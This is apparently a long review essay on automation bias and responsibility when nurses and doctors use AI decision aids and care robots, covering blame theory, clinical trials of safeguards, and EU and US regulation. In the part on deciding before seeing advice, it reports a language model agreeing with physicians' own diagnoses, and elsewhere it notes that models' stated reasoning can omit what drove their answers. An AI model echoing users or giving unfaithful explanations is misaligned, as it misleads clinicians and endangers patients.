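A caregiver can be responsible without feeling responsible. A nurse who follows a robot's advice without checking the chart may sincerely think that the robot made the decision, but she is still responsible because she could have checked. If she doesn't feel responsible, she loses a reason to check next time.

A caregiver can also feel responsible without being at fault. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel a kind of regret that a bystander does not, and people would think it strange if he didn't. A nurse who did everything right may feel the same after a death on her shift. Her colleagues can understand the feeling without treating it as evidence of fault.

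Critics of decision aids mostly fear that caregivers will stop feeling responsible and use "the system recommended it" as an excuse. The intensive care nurses whom Sengul and colleagues interviewed rejected that excuse. One said that if nurses followed AI advice without question and harmed a patient, "then the fault is ours". Most of them had hardly used AI, so this attitude may not last through years of routine use.

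"The system recommended it" is sometimes a good answer when a caregiver is asked to explain an action. *Should Care Robots Answer* (Kropf, 2026) gives a framework for telling when. People are answerable for an action when others may fairly demand an explanation, for example because the action affected them. The explanation should sincerely state the person's own reasons, rather than the chain of causes that led to the result, and appeal to standards that others could at least accept. A good enough explanation can clear the person of blame.

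By this test, "the system recommended it" is incomplete. It describes what came before the decision, but not why the clinician thought it right to follow the recommendation. She could complete it by saying that the tool had worked well for similar patients, that she had examined this one and found nothing to contradict the recommendation, and that waiting would have been dangerous. A doctor who followed a textbook would have to explain her decision in much the same way.

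A clinician may also follow advice she does not believe. In 2020, Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens warned that machine learning in healthcare could encourage defensive decisions, in which clinicians defer to an algorithm to protect themselves from liability.

A simple model shows how strong this incentive could be. Suppose a doctor must choose between two treatments, exactly one of which is right, and a mistake either way would harm the patient equally. She thinks the program's choice has a probability *q* of being right. She expects blame *b* if she follows the program and is wrong, and blame *B* if she overrides it and is wrong. Her expected blame is (1 − *q*)*b* if she follows the advice and *qB* if she overrides it. Following is therefore safer for her whenever:

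*q* > *b* / (*b* + *B*)

For the patient's sake, a caregiver should follow the program's advice only if she thinks it has more than a 50% chance of being right. But if she would be blamed four times as much for wrongly overriding the program as for following wrong advice, the threshold that minimizes her blame falls to 20%. She could then protect herself by following advice that she thinks has only a 30% chance of being right.

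A moral crumple zone creates the opposite incentive. If the hospital treats every harm that follows accepted advice as the doctor's failure to check, *b* may be four times *B*. Her threshold then rises to 0.8, and she is safer rejecting advice she thinks is 70% likely to be right. The patient does best when *b* and *B* are equal, because the doctor then gains nothing by blaming the tool or ignoring it.

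Grote and Berens argue on philosophical grounds that clinicians may defer to a tool to protect themselves from blame, but nobody seems to have measured how often this happens. The experiments with planted errors are little help because participants faced no lawsuits or disciplinary hearings. Records of accepted advice are little help either, because they don't show whether a doctor was convinced or was protecting herself. Training clinicians to question the tool would do little for those who follow it to protect themselves, since they already doubt it.

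A weaker sense of responsibility might also have benefits. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* defends some responsibility gaps because certain choices are tragic, meaning that a person wrongs somebody whatever she decides. If two patients need the last intensive care bed, a program that chooses between them could spare a doctor years of guilt. But somebody had to decide how the program ranks patients, and the relatives of the patient who didn't get the bed could fairly ask that person to defend the ranking.

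### Whether only humans can be responsible

Writers on the ethics of care mostly hold that responsibility stays with humans. Andtfolk and Estman (2026), in *Social Assistive Robots in Healthcare*, base this view on the nursing theorist Katie Eriksson's idea of caritative caring, in which a caregiver responds with compassion to another person's suffering. Responsibility in this sense includes being able to answer for one's actions. A robot carries out programmed functions and cannot answer for them, so responsibility remains with caregivers, designers and institutions.

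Kimani reaches a similar conclusion from the political theorist Joan Tronto, who divides care into attentiveness, responsibility, competence and responsiveness. A caregiver takes responsibility for a person as well as for a task. A robot might give every dose on time while nobody takes responsibility for finding out why the patient has stopped eating. Nils-Frederic Wagner (2026), in *Why care resists coding*, also includes answerability in his definition of care, meaning that someone must be able to answer for how a patient's needs were understood and met.

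The position that a human must always be responsible could make scapegoating worse, because when no human had enough control or knowledge, a hospital may blame whoever was closest to the patient. Its defenders can reply that the responsible human need not be a nurse, since Andtfolk and Estman also name designers and institutions. They can also separate blame for the past from responsibility for what happens next. A hospital director who could not have foreseen a death can still take responsibility for investigating it, telling the family the truth and preventing another one. This reply works only if hospitals actually consider more than the bedside staff when they assign responsibility.

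Some philosophers think robots could bear part of the responsibility. *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* argues that a robot could qualify as morally responsible if it reliably behaved according to moral norms. But it concedes that people might see no point in blaming or punishing a robot, even one that had caused a mass killing, and would hold the humans behind it responsible where they could. The philosopher Christian List compares some AI systems to group agents such as companies, which can be responsible as a whole. However, a company can pay compensation and change its policies, and its directors can apologise, whereas today's care robots have no money or policies of their own.

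Kropf argues that patients may fairly demand explanations from care robots, although robots are not accountable as people are. A robot could help investigators by reporting that it found no allergy in the record, but it could not meet the requirement of sincerity, because it has no reasons of its own to be honest about. According to the University of Graz's *Kropf, Spöck und Werner* (2026), he and two colleagues have also argued that robots can be targets of "thin blame" without being moral agents. In another article, Kropf suggests that future super-intelligent robots could fill responsibility gaps, but this does not help nurses who work with today's robots.

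Meacham and Studley, in *Care is in the Air*, question whether care requires responsibility. They accept that a responsible being must probably be open to sanctions, and that this may require some concern for its own continued existence, which robots lack. But they suggest that a robot can help create an "environment of care" if people can reasonably expect it to keep responding to their needs. This is plausible for a robot that soothes an anxious resident. After a fatal dose, though, the family needs someone who can explain what happened and make amends, which a robot cannot do just by behaving predictably.

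### Sharing responsibility across a team

A sociotechnical account considers people, machines and institutions together. A nurse who relies on a care robot rarely knows enough about its software to judge for herself whether it is trustworthy. She trusts the engineers to have tested it, the hospital to maintain it and her colleagues to keep the records up to date. This sociotechnical trust can be misplaced even when the robot works perfectly, as in the allergy case.

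If trust depends on so many people, responsibility should be shared among them. The German Ethics Council's *Robotics for Good Care* (2020) distinguishes three levels of responsibility for care robots, which correspond roughly to the people giving and receiving care (micro), the institutions they belong to (meso), and society as a whole (macro). The unlucky nurse would be at the micro level, and the institution's decision to keep two records would be at the meso level.

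Kimani objects that when a whole network is responsible, a patient's need can become nobody's particular concern. The same can happen to safety checks. If two people each catch 90% of errors independently, one error in 100 gets past both. If four people each catch only half because they rely on the others, about six in 100 get through. Wagner warns that combining human and AI care can fragment responsibility unless hospitals make clear which human is accountable.

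A practical remedy for this problem is to assign specific duties to the people who share the work. In her later paper, Kimani argues that institutions must specify who is responsible for what and who has to answer for it, even though many people and systems may influence what happens. In the allergy case, one named person could be responsible for merging the two records and another for checking the robot's settings after each update. The hospital could also appoint someone who agrees in advance to answer to patients for the robot, including for failures she could not have predicted. Families would then know whom to ask, though she would not deserve blame for every accident.

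People who share responsibility are each fully responsible for their own failures. If the evening nurse ignored a chart in front of her, the failures of the three other parties do not reduce her responsibility, even if the managers ignored an obvious risk.

### When following the tool is the responsible choice

Caregivers sometimes act responsibly by following a tool even though they cannot explain its advice. Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly how they work, because trials have shown that patients do better with them. A clinician can have the same kind of reason to follow a validated tool that outperforms her at a particular task. If the advice turns out to be wrong, her decision to follow it may still have been good.

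Researchers validate a tool on groups, but a caregiver is responsible for one patient, who may be unlike the people in its training data. A caregiver who says the tool was validated could therefore be making a more respectable version of the excuse that the system recommended it. Many tools are also opaque, so she cannot see whether the advice reflects what makes this patient unusual.

Defenders can answer that relying on an aid responsibly includes watching for signs that the case is an exception. In the blood thinner case, the doctor did not need to know how the program weighed its data, only to ask the nurse whether anything had happened that evening. If the nurse had said no, and nobody on the ward had known about the fall, accepting the recommendation would have been responsible even though the man bled. Because the doctor didn't ask, she is partly to blame, along with whoever failed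 to record the fall and the managers who gave her only a minute to decide.

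## Which safeguards keep the caregiver thinking

The doctor who prescribed the blood thinner needed to ask one question, but nothing in her routine prompted her to. Safeguards can prompt such questions by changing when caregivers see advice, or by hiding advice that is probably wrong. They can also give caregivers information for judging the advice, or prepare them and their workplaces before the tool arrives. Researchers have tested some of these measures on clinicians, mostly with written cases, and all of them have drawbacks.

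### Deciding before seeing the advice

Anchoring begins when a caregiver sees a suggestion before forming her own view. The obvious remedy is to have her commit to an answer first. In *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, an interview study on detecting skin cancer, a few very experienced clinicians described consulting AI only when they were still unsure after judging the case themselves.

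*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders of work in 70 American physicians. The decision aid was GPT-4 with special instructions. Each physician had an hour for up to six written cases. For each case, they gave three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps.

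In the AI-first group, 27 physicians saw the program's analysis before they answered. In the AI-second group, 43 physicians answered with conventional resources such as Google and PubMed, then gave their answers to the program, read its analysis and kept or revised what they had written. The program also compared its diagnoses with the physician's and criticised both. Graders who did not know the source of each answer scored it:

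| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| Physicians with AI second | 82% |
| Physicians with AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The abstract gives 90% for the AI alone, which matches the median rather than the average. Physicians scored significantly higher with the AI than with conventional resources, whether they used the AI first or second, but their scores with it did not differ significantly from those of the AI alone. The AI-first group scored 3.0 percentage points higher than the AI-second group, but this difference was not significant (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points.

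The trial is weak evidence about whether deciding first protects physicians from wrong advice, even though its results may seem to count against the practice. The researchers planted no errors, and the program was better at these cases than the physicians were, so anchoring on its answers would have raised their scores.

Deciding first did make it possible to see when the advice made decisions worse. After physicians in the AI-second group read the program's analysis, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. A hospital that records first answers can count the cases that got worse and look for a pattern. If it shows the advice immediately, it has no first answer to compare with the final decision.

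The trial also showed that a physician's answers can influence the program's second opinion. Everett and colleagues had instructed the program to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answers. Yet in a sample of 58 cases, its list of diagnoses included all three of the physician's in 48% of cases when it had received them first, compared with 3% when it had not. Language models tend to agree with their users, which Everett and colleagues link to training that rewards answers people like. A physician with a wrong diagnosis might therefore find it on the program's list and take this as confirmation. Developers could prevent this by having the program finish its analysis before it receives the physician's answers.

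Deciding first takes time. Cases took 688 seconds on average in the AI-second group and 631 in the AI-first group, a difference that could be due to chance. Without the six physicians who had not followed the instructions, the gap grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant. For a clinician who makes 30 such decisions in a shift, that would add 46 minutes.

Another drawback is that people may defend an answer once they have given it. The dermatologists described earlier, who decided before seeing the AI's answer, kept 90% of their wrong answers when the AI was right. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* summarises a meta-analysis of 52 studies in which clinicians who considered AI output alongside their own assessment did better than teams in which one party handed the case to the other. This finding does not settle which order is best, because handing off a case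 is not quite the same as deciding first and then revising.

Much depends on what happens when the clinician and the tool disagree. Take the earlier example of a clinician who is right 80% of the time and a tool that is right 90% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, then in 1,000 cases both are right in 720, only the tool in 180, only the clinician in 80 and neither in 20. Suppose that a new measurement or a colleague's opinion settles 80% of the disagreements correctly, whichever side is right. The number of right decisions is then:

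720 + 0.8 × (180 + 80) = 928

That is about the same as the 931 in the earlier example, where the clinician accepted half of the wrong advice. But she now makes the right decision in 64 of the 100 cases where the tool is wrong, instead of 40. She also makes more mistakes when the tool is right (36 instead of 9), and somebody has to do at least 260 extra checks. If those checks settled fewer than about 69% of the disagreements correctly, she would do better on average by always following the tool.

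### Withholding doubtful advice

In selective prediction, software hides output that is likely to be wrong, so the clinician cannot accept it uncritically and makes the decision herself. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar, a Harvard researcher whose team studied 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. AI assistance did not improve their accuracy on average. It worked best when the radiologist was unsure and the AI was confident, and it did harm when the AI was uncertain. Rajpurkar proposed showing AI advice only to clinicians who are unsure.

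Developers usually evaluate selective prediction in simulations, which assume that clinicians who get no advice decide as if the tool did not exist. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption with 259 hospital clinicians in nine American states. Each clinician read nine cases of acute respiratory failure, which can result from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease or a combination of them. For each possible cause, the clinician decided whether to give the standard treatment.

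The clinicians judged the first three cases without AI. For the other six, the program gave a likelihood score for each disease. One group saw all the scores. In the other group, the message "the model defers to you" replaced the scores that were likely to mislead. The results below cover only the decisions for which the program's output was potentially harmful:

| | No AI | Wrong advice shown | Advice withheld |
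|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment decisions that were right | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the advice brought unneeded treatment back to about the level without AI, but did not reduce missed treatment. Clinicians still missed about 11 more of every 100 needed treatments than they did without AI. An unnecessary course of antibiotics is often less harmful than untreated pneumonia, so patients could be worse off even if overall accuracy improves.

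The overall gain is uncertain too. Jabbour and colleagues compared each form of AI advice with no AI, but report no direct test of whether 55% is significantly better than 50%. They also knew the right diagnoses, so they could withhold every wrong score, along with a few right ones. A real program would have to estimate which of its scores were likely to be wrong, and would still show some wrong scores that it had rated as likely to be right.

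Before they could continue, the clinicians had to confirm that the message meant the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition" and that they should make their own assessment. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some still took the missing score to mean that the disease was absent. The diseases with visible scores may also have come to mind more easily and seemed more likely.

The sensible habit of treating silence from most alarms as good news may add to the problem. In the earlier example of an early warning score, patients without an alert had less than a quarter of the average risk, so a nurse is right to find a quiet screen somewhat reassuring. But if the program is silent because it could not assess the patient, or because somebody has unplugged the sensor, she can't infer anything about the risk from the silence.

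The display should therefore distinguish "low risk" from "not assessed". The message in the experiment already made a similar distinction, so wording alone may not be enough. A specific instruction, such as "not assessed: count the breaths for one minute", might work better, but Jabbour and colleagues did not test one. Familiarity may also help. Among clinicians who had never used a decision aid, the rate of missed treatments was 13 percentage points higher when the AI withheld its advice than when they worked without AI. Among clinicians who had used one, the difference was 2 points. The experienced users were also older and more often physicians, so experience with decision aids may not explain the smaller difference.

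### Explanations and displayed uncertainty

Caregivers often accept advice because checking it takes effort. An explanation could reduce that effort by showing what the advice is based on. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), a randomised study of 457 clinicians in 13 American states, again with cases of acute respiratory failure. Half saw only the AI's predictions, and the others also saw a heatmap highlighting the parts of the chest X-ray that most influenced the prediction.

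Each clinician saw three predictions from a reasonably accurate model and three from a deliberately biased one. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that predicted pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Its heatmap pointed to signs of low bone density, which are common at that age but irrelevant to pneumonia.

Without AI, the clinicians diagnosed correctly 73.0% of the time. The standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and 4.4 with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without heatmaps and 9.1 with them. The heatmaps may have reduced the harm slightly, but the 2.3-point difference was not significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2).

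A heatmap shows where the model found something, but not what it found or why that matters. To spot the error, a clinician would have to realise that the highlighted area reflected bone density. If a biased model happened to highlight part of the lung, she might even think the model had found pneumonia there.

Bokov and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which a language model's written explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, although the explanations contained errors. Bokov and colleagues also cite evidence that a model's stated reasoning can leave out the information that determined its answer. A clinician who checks the explanation may therefore miss the basis for the answer.

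Even an explanation without errors can mislead. For the confused patient on morphine, a program might suggest a urinary infection and list his age, sudden confusion and cloudy urine as evidence. All three are true, but none rules out an overdose. The program would help the nurse more by noting that nobody had recorded his breathing rate since the morning and that a slow rate would point to morphine. The program in Everett and colleagues' trial did list evidence against each diagnosis, but the trial cannot show how much this contributed to the physicians' scores.

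Software can also display how likely its advice is to be wrong. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) is the protocol for a randomised trial of such a display, and a 2026 preprint of the same title gives the results. In the trial, 72 physicians with training in AI diagnosed six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors.

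Half of the physicians also learned how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark, and saw a numerical rating and a red, yellow or green light for each case. The rating was an average across three language models from different families. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9) than those who had only the recommendations. The trial tested the benchmark figure and the case ratings together, so it cannot show which helped.

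This is among the more encouraging results for any safeguard, but the coloured light is also automated advice and can be wrong. Suppose a tool gives wrong recommendations in 100 of 1,000 cases, and a warning light turns red for 80 of the wrong recommendations and 90 of the 900 right ones. Of the 830 recommendations with a green light, only 20 (2.4%) are wrong. If the clinician accepts 90% of the wrong recommendations marked green and 20% of those marked red, she accepts 34 wrong recommendations (18 + 16). Without the light, she would have accepted 50 at the rate assumed earlier.

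The light helps in this example even though she trusts green too much. It would help less if the models behind it tended to make the same mistakes as the tool. It might also lead her to reject some of the 90 correct recommendations that it marks red.

### Training and practice

Lectures on the limits of AI do not fully protect clinicians from wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, flawed recommendations still lowered the trained physicians' scores.

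Trainees may learn more from encountering errors themselves. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot exercise in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then used a chatbot while working on a diagnosis. A ward could do something similar by showing nurses a dozen actual failures of its own decision aid and asking what they have in common. If most involve outdated breathing rates, the nurses will know what to check. Doing this before a patient comes to harm would counter the trust that builds up after many correct suggestions in a row.

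Such training could also make nurses too suspicious. If half of the advice in a course is wrong, they may later reject good advice from a tool that is wrong 4% of the time. Instructors should therefore tell nurses the tool's real error rate and teach them to recognise when it is most likely to be wrong.

Practice without the tool is meant to preserve the skill a caregiver needs to notice a mistake, but it can harm patients. In the earlier example, the clinician was right 93% of the time with the tool and 80% without it, so every 100 unaided decisions would mean about 13 more mistakes unless somebody checked them. Simulated cases avoid this risk. On real cases, the clinician could record her own decision before opening the advice, which gives her practice while the patient still benefits from the tool. She would also need to find out later how the patient fared, because otherwise the tool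 would be her only source of feedback and she might learn its mistakes.

Caregivers who work with robots also need what could be called care-robot literacy. They should know which facts a robot has measured itself and which it has taken from the record, what it does when information is missing, and how to stop it. If a robot reports that a patient's temperature is normal, the nurse should know when somebody last checked its sensor against a thermometer. *From Algorithm to Bedside* lists seven questions for clinicians to ask about any AI tool, including which decision it changes, whether researchers studied similar patients, and what happens when it is wrong. Most apply equally well to robots, and a nursing home could ask them before buying one.

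### Designing and choosing a care robot

A nurse with no time to check advice cannot make up for that by being careful. Some safeguards therefore have to come earlier, when engineers design a robot or an institution decides whether to use it.

The ethicist Aimee van Wynsberghe developed care-centred value-sensitive design, in which designers begin with the values of good care. They consider how a robot would affect each of Joan Tronto's four elements of care, one of which is attentiveness, in a particular care practice and setting and for the particular people involved. If a robot reports on sleeping residents, designers concerned with attentiveness would ask whether a carer will still notice how a resident normally breathes. They might then have the robot prompt her to look in on each resident once a night, even when it has detected nothing unusual.

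*READY?*, by Lienenbrink, Behrens and colleagues, gives institutions a structured way to discuss the use of robots in nursing care. Managers, nurses, technicians and representatives of patients or residents meet for up to four hours with an outside moderator. They answer questions in six categories, including care, ethics, technology and costs. For example, they consider whether people can refuse the robot and whether the institution can avoid becoming dependent on it.

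The group agrees on a green, yellow or red answer to each question. Green means nothing needs discussing, yellow means the robot is acceptable under certain conditions, and red means the institution cannot currently meet the requirement. A chart then shows where the institution is well prepared and where it is not.

The researchers tried the tool at four German institutions in 2023, then held four focus groups and surveyed 32 participants. Twenty-eight agreed at least somewhat that the workshop had been of significant benefit, and 26 thought the tool structured the discussion fairly well or better. But 13 found the questions hard to understand. One hospital participant worried that with so few possible answers it would be "easy to limit the results afterwards according to your own ideas". None of the institutions was using robots in nursing care, so much of the discussion was hypothetical.

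A twelve-person workshop takes up to 48 person-hours, which is little compared with the cost of a bad purchase. In the case of the unlucky nurse, a meeting between nurses and computer staff might have revealed that the robot would have no access to the paper charts. But Lienenbrink and colleagues measured what participants thought of the workshop, not what happened to patients. No one seems to have tested whether READY or van Wynsberghe's approach makes caregivers less likely to accept wrong advice.

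### One fall-risk decision from start to finish

The following hypothetical case combines several of these safeguards. An 84-year-old man in a nursing home started a new blood pressure tablet two days ago. The prescription is in the pharmacy's system but has not yet reached his care record. At 9 pm, a nurse must decide whether he needs help getting to the toilet during the night. A care robot on the corridor runs a program that estimates each resident's risk of falling.

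The robot has calculated its advice but does not display it yet. The nurse watches the man stand up, grip the bed rail and sway. She enters "high risk, help him to the toilet". The robot shows its own estimate, "low risk, no extra visits", only after she has entered hers. The screen also shows that his last walking test was six days ago and that nobody has measured his blood pressure while he was standing.

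The two assessments disagree, so the home follows its rule of taking the more protective course until somebody has checked. A colleague who doesn't know the result of either assessment measures his blood pressure. His systolic pressure falls from 142 lying down to 116 after he stands up, which is enough to explain the swaying. The nurse decides he will have help during the night and asks the doctor to review his medicines.

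| Step | Who is responsible | What goes into the record |
|---|---|---|
| First judgement | Nurse | Her assessment, the reason for it and the time |
| Advice | The home's manager, for keeping the program in working order | The estimate, the age of its data and what is missing |
| Check | Colleague | Both blood pressure readings |
| Decision for the night | Nurse | Help to the toilet, and why she departed from the advice |
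| Review of the tablet | Doctor | Whether to continue, change or stop it |
| Follow-up the next day | A named senior nurse | The missing prescription, and the case as an error by the program |

If the nurse had also judged the risk to be low, perhaps because she relied on the same six-day-old walking test as the program, no disagreement would have prompted the check. The home could therefore require a standing blood pressure reading after every medicine change that might affect blood pressure, and have the pharmacy notify the nurse directly. If the robot had displayed "not assessed", she would have kept to her own assessment and asked for the same reading.

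If the whole procedure took ten minutes, doing it for forty residents would take nearly seven hours. The home would have to reserve it for residents with a new medicine, a recent fall or a visible change, and keep some ordinary night rounds for everyone else. On a night with only one carer, nobody else could make the independent check. She could take the readings herself, but she would already know both assessments. The manager who planned the shift should record that the home had gone without that safeguard.

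## What law and professional codes require

A manager who leaves one carer alone with forty residents, with no one to make an independent check, may be breaking a rule, depending on the country, the purpose for which the maker sells the device and, in the European Union, the date. European and American regulators both name automation bias. European lawmakers require makers to help users guard against it, while the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses it to decide which software to regulate.

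### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, reserves many of its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. It divides these duties between the provider, usually the maker, and the deployer, here the hospital, nursing home or home-care service. A daughter who uses a robot to look after her father at home does not have a deployer's duties, because the Act exempts personal use from them.

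Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use (European Commission, *Article 14*, text as amended in July 2026). The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output in any situation, and stop the system in a safe state. For a bed that turns patients automatically, a safe stop presumably means one that doesn't leave the patient at risk of falling off the mattress.

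Providers must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, particularly when a system gives recommendations. The article sets no limit on how much wrong advice overseers may accept. A warning in the manual and an hour's training might satisfy the wording, though much longer training did not fully protect the physicians in the Pakistani trial. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier examine how unevenly the law divides the work of countering the bias between providers and deployers. The division matters because providers design the screen, while deployers such as hospitals decide how many patients a nurse has when she reads it.

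The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the duties of an institution that deploys a system. The institution must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system, suspend it if it has reason to think the system presents a risk, and report serious incidents. It must also keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months, and tell affected workers and their representatives before using the system at work.

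A deployer that controls the input data must also ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. If the robot in the case of the unlucky nurse counted as high-risk, the hospital would struggle to show that its data met this standard, because it had two sets of records.

Authorities will have to decide what counts as proof of effective oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), a position paper, describes a range from simple checklists to costly experiments. An inspector with a checklist can confirm that a stop button exists, but finding out whether nurses catch wrong advice requires counting how often they do. If a tool is wrong 4% of the time, a hospital needs about 1,250 recommendations to collect 50 wrong ones, and someone has to establish which ones are wrong. If its nurses caught 40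 of the 50, the estimated catch rate would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 67% to 89%.

### Which devices are high-risk, and from when

A system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to. According to the European Commission's *Article 6* page, this applies when the AI is a product, or a safety component of a product, under one of the EU safety laws listed in the Act's Annex I, and that product needs an assessment by an outside body before sale. The law on medical devices is on the list, and it generally requires an outside assessment for software that informs diagnosis or treatment, so early warning scores and diagnostic programs will normally be high-risk. For AI in medical devices, the duties apply from 2 August 2028, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

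A robot is not high-risk just because it has a physical body. Ordinary patient hoists are in the lowest class of medical device, which makers certify themselves, so a lifting robot that stayed in that class would not meet the second condition. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat AI as a safety component if it is meant to prevent harm or if its failure would endanger someone. A camera system that stops a robot when a person comes too close is a safety component, but a program that picks music for a connected toy is not. The July amendments then narrowed the definition, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), so some of the draft's examples may no longer hold.

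The law is less clear for delivery robots. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* lists machinery as a special case, and the amendments seem to have moved it to Section B of Annex I. According to the Commission's draft, Article 14 does not apply directly to products in that section. The oversight rules for a robot that only carries linen would then have to come from machinery law.

A system can also be high-risk because it is used for a purpose listed in Annex III, such as emergency patient triage, emotion recognition, or allocating work according to workers' behaviour or personal traits. The labour-ward scheduler considered how busy each nurse was, so it would probably fall outside the last category, but a version that ranked nurses by their past speed might fall within it. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the date the high-risk rules start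 to apply to these uses.

Article 6 exempts some Annex III systems from the high-risk category if they pose no significant risk, such as one that only improves work a person has already finished. But an Annex III system that profiles individuals is always high-risk. Automatically evaluating a patient's health from personal data probably counts as profiling, so triage software could seldom use the exemption.

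| Device | Likely status | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning score or diagnostic program | High-risk as a medical device | 2 August 2028 |
| Emergency triage software | High-risk because of its use | 2 December 2027 |
| Companion robot that infers emotions from faces or voices | High-risk because of its use | 2 December 2027 |
| Delivery robot with no medical purpose | Probably left to machinery law | Article 14 does not apply directly |
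| Companion robot that only chats | Probably not high-risk | No date |

Mondaq's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* explains that, under the draft, human involvement does not affect whether a system is classified as high-risk. A maker therefore cannot avoid the category by keeping a nurse in charge, and a system classified as high-risk must have human oversight.

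Under Article 111, these duties apply to systems that were on the market or in use before the relevant date only if their design later changes significantly. In 2030, a hospital could therefore still be using a decision aid whose maker never had to meet Article 14.

### The FDA's test of independent review

In the United States, a clinician's ability to check the advice can take software out of device regulation altogether. In 2016, Congress excluded some clinical decision support from the legal definition of a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding guidance document, explains how the agency interprets the exclusion. Software must meet all four of these conditions:

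1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from sensors or laboratory instruments.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a diagnosis or a single blood pressure reading.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional, without replacing or directing her judgement.
4. It enables her to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on it.

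The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth condition by stating which patients the software is for and what data it needs. They should also describe in plain language how they built and tested it, so that a clinician can judge whether it suits her patients. The output should identify missing or unexpected values for the individual patient, which is the kind of warning that the nurse with the confused patient on morphine needed.

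The FDA describes automation bias much as researchers do, including errors of commission and omission, and considers it worse when people must act urgently. A clinician in a hurry probably won't have time to review the basis of the advice, so software for time-critical decisions fails the fourth condition however well its makers explain it.

In the guidance's examples, a program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease from facts such as blood pressure and smoking can avoid device requirements, but one that uses the same facts to predict an event in the next 24 hours is a device. Programs that raise an alarm for sepsis, or that use hourly pulse and oxygen readings to detect deterioration, are also devices. By that standard, so are early warning scores such as eCARTv5.

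Those examples are far apart, and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the agency has still not defined "time critical". A nurse deciding at 9 pm whether a resident needs help during the night has more than a minute but less than a day.

The fourth condition concerns what the software enables clinicians to do, so nobody has to show that nurses on a working ward actually review its advice, although the FDA suggests that some developers may need usability tests. An explanation may also meet the condition without helping anyone find a mistake, as the heatmap experiment suggests. The FDA's approach still gives developers a reason to disclose missing data and weak evidence.

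The guidance does not discuss robots, but its conditions imply that whether a robot's software counts as a device depends on its function. Software that reads out a known drug interaction from the record could fall outside the definition. Software that interprets a patient's heart rhythm from the robot's own sensors fails the first condition. A robot that gives an antibiotic itself does more than support a professional's decision, so the exclusion doesn't cover it.

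The exclusion also does not cover advice to families. The FDA uses "caregiver" for people who are not health care professionals, and software that gives caregivers or patients treatment recommendations is a device. The same recommendation might not be regulated if it went to a visiting nurse. This distinction makes sense in principle because family members usually have less training to judge the evidence. In practice, the FDA chooses not to enforce device requirements for some low-risk functions, and it refers developers of family tools to several older policies. A family would find it hard to tell from the product which rules its maker had to follow.

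### State laws on overriding an algorithm

According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the U.S. Congress had passed no significant law on AI in healthcare by May 2026, although several states had. Federal proposals included the Senate's *Right to Override Act*, which would protect professionals who override AI advice.

California has come closest to enacting such a right. Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026) explains Assembly Bill 1979, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. When AI informs care, hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices must take reasonable steps to preserve licensed staff's ability to exercise independent professional judgement. They may not let AI independently perform clinical functions that require a licence, or let it direct unlicensed staff to perform them. A hospital could therefore not let a robot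 talk an unlicensed assistant through a task that the law reserves for nurses.

Nurses' unions wanted stronger protections, such as those in California's Assembly Bill 2575, which would have protected workers from retaliation for using their professional judgement. The governor vetoed the bill on 30 September 2026 (CalMatters, *AB 2575*, 2026). Under an early version, according to an analysis for the California Legislature, workers could have complained to the state's Labor Commissioner, and employers would have had to tell them that they were permitted to override the AI tool. National Nurses United, a union, argued that the bill would stop AI companies from defending themselves by scapegoating the worker who had used the tool.

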